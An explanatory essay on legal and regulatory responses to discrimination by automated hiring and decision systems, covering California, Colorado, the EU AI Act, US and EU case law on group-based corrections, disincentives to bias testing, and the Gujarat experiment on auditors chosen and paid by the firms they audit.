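- **California.** Regulations in force since 1 October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decisions. They make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a case, and require it to keep the records for four years. In June 2026 the judge in the Workday case also let claims under California law go ahead because the company has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.
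- **Colorado.** A 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado has therefore moved down the list of powers, from a duty to prevent harm towards a duty to inform people about decisions.

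### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more authority on paper. It classes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. Under strict conditions, developers may use sensitive data such as ethnic origin for this work, which removes one common excuse for not testing. A developer that finds its system in breach of the Act must correct, disable or withdraw it, and national authorities can order the developer to do so.

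None of these duties applied to such systems in December 2026. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU's institutions agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027. Systems on the market by the starting date are mostly exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those meant for public authorities must comply by a fixed deadline.

The Act also sets no numerical limit on disparities and gives people who suffer discrimination no right to compensation. They have to rely on existing equality law, which applies to decisions made with a model. The Netherlands used ordinary public authority to stop DUO's profiling and compensate students, without waiting for the Act.

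### When correcting by group is unlawful

A regulator with all five powers could still order only lawful remedies, and the law restricts corrections that treat people differently by group. The leading American case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003 New Haven held promotion exams for firefighters. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed and 6 of 19 Black candidates did, so the Black pass rate was 54% of the white rate. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. A group of firefighters who had done well sued; one was Hispanic and the rest were white.

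The Supreme Court ruled for them five to four. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was itself discrimination, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping them would make it liable. A ratio below four fifths was not enough, because the city also needed evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good alternative with less unequal results.

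Since 1991, federal law has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race, sex, religion or national origin. Using a separate threshold for each group is therefore legally very risky in American hiring, even though this method matched or beat every other debiasing method in Cruz and Hardt's experiments.

These rules leave room for corrections at the design stage. The Court said in *Ricci* that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. An employer could replace a biased label or drop an input that has nothing to do with the job. It could also compare two equally accurate models and adopt the one that selects women at 85 per cent of the men's rate rather than 60 per cent. Each applicant would then face the same rule. The June 2026 opinion makes such corrections less legally secure, because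 it objects to pressure on employers to think about race at all, but courts may not follow it.

The kidney policy applied only to Black patients, but it corrected individual results rather than giving all Black patients a preference. The old formula had treated them differently by race, and each correction depended on how the formula had changed that patient's own result. A Black candidate whose past tests would not have qualified with or without the formula's adjustment for race gained nothing.

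Structural inequality is much harder to remedy this way. The Supreme Court has held that discrimination in society at large does not justify racial preferences. In the redlining example, today's lender did not create the gap in family savings, so a court would probably not let it approve loans by race to close that gap. The public fund suggested earlier would avoid this problem because it would cover everyone who loses a job, whatever their race.

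European law is somewhat more permissive but also restricts automatic preferences. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a Bremen rule that automatically favored equally qualified women in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because selectors could still choose a man for reasons specific to him. Software that adds a fixed number of points to every woman's score would look more like the Bremen rule. Correcting scores that understate women's qualifications may be easier to defend, as Weerts and colleagues' argument about biased measurement implies.

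### When liability discourages testing

Firms that may have to pay for a bias have a reason not to look for it. Local Law 144 makes the problem worse because it requires employers to publish the figures a lawyer would need to sue them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, and note that a federal or private case can cost much more.

Suppose that publishing a ratio of 0.7 would add a 10 per cent chance of a lawsuit costing $8 million. The expected cost is $800,000. If the employer stays silent and has a 10 per cent chance of paying the full fine, its expected cost is about $55,000. Even with a 50 per cent chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $1.6 million before publishing became cheaper.

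The June 2026 opinion also makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). A firm that tests and then changes its model might face a claim that it acted because of race, while a firm that does not test could still lose a private disparate-impact case.

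Removing liability would solve the first problem, but it would also remove compensation. California's approach is better because a court can count an employer's failure to test against it. A legislature could also offer a safe harbour, which would protect firms from penalties if they publish a disparity and repair it by a deadline. To be fair to people the model had already rejected, such a law would need to preserve their right to compensation, but that would leave firms with some incentive to stay silent. The remaining option is to have a regulator run the tests, so that a firm cannot avoid the results by not testing.

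### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

Even a firm that must commission an audit may be able to choose a friendly auditor. New York bars auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a financial interest in either, but it keeps no list of approved auditors and lets the employer hire any other auditor. The best evidence on letting firms choose their own auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat.

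Under the usual system, plants chose their own auditors and often paid them less than an honest audit would cost. Independent engineers repeated the measurements and found that 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit.

For a random half of the plants, the researchers changed four things. They assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund, had engineers recheck a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors became 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Some of them worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people. The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most.

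The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most. Gujarat's regulator could already close a plant or disconnect its water and electricity, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so those plants had reason to fear honest reports. The regulator had the same powers over both halves of the sample, so the experiment measures the effect of adding reliable audits to existing authority, but not how much that authority contributed.

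A city could copy most of this for hiring tools by charging employers a fee, assigning auditors at random and rechecking some of their work. Rechecking would be harder than in Gujarat, where an engineer could take a new sample at the same chimney. A second auditor of a hiring model needs the applicants' records and often the vendor's cooperation, so the city would first have to give itself the power to require access, which Local Law 144 left out.
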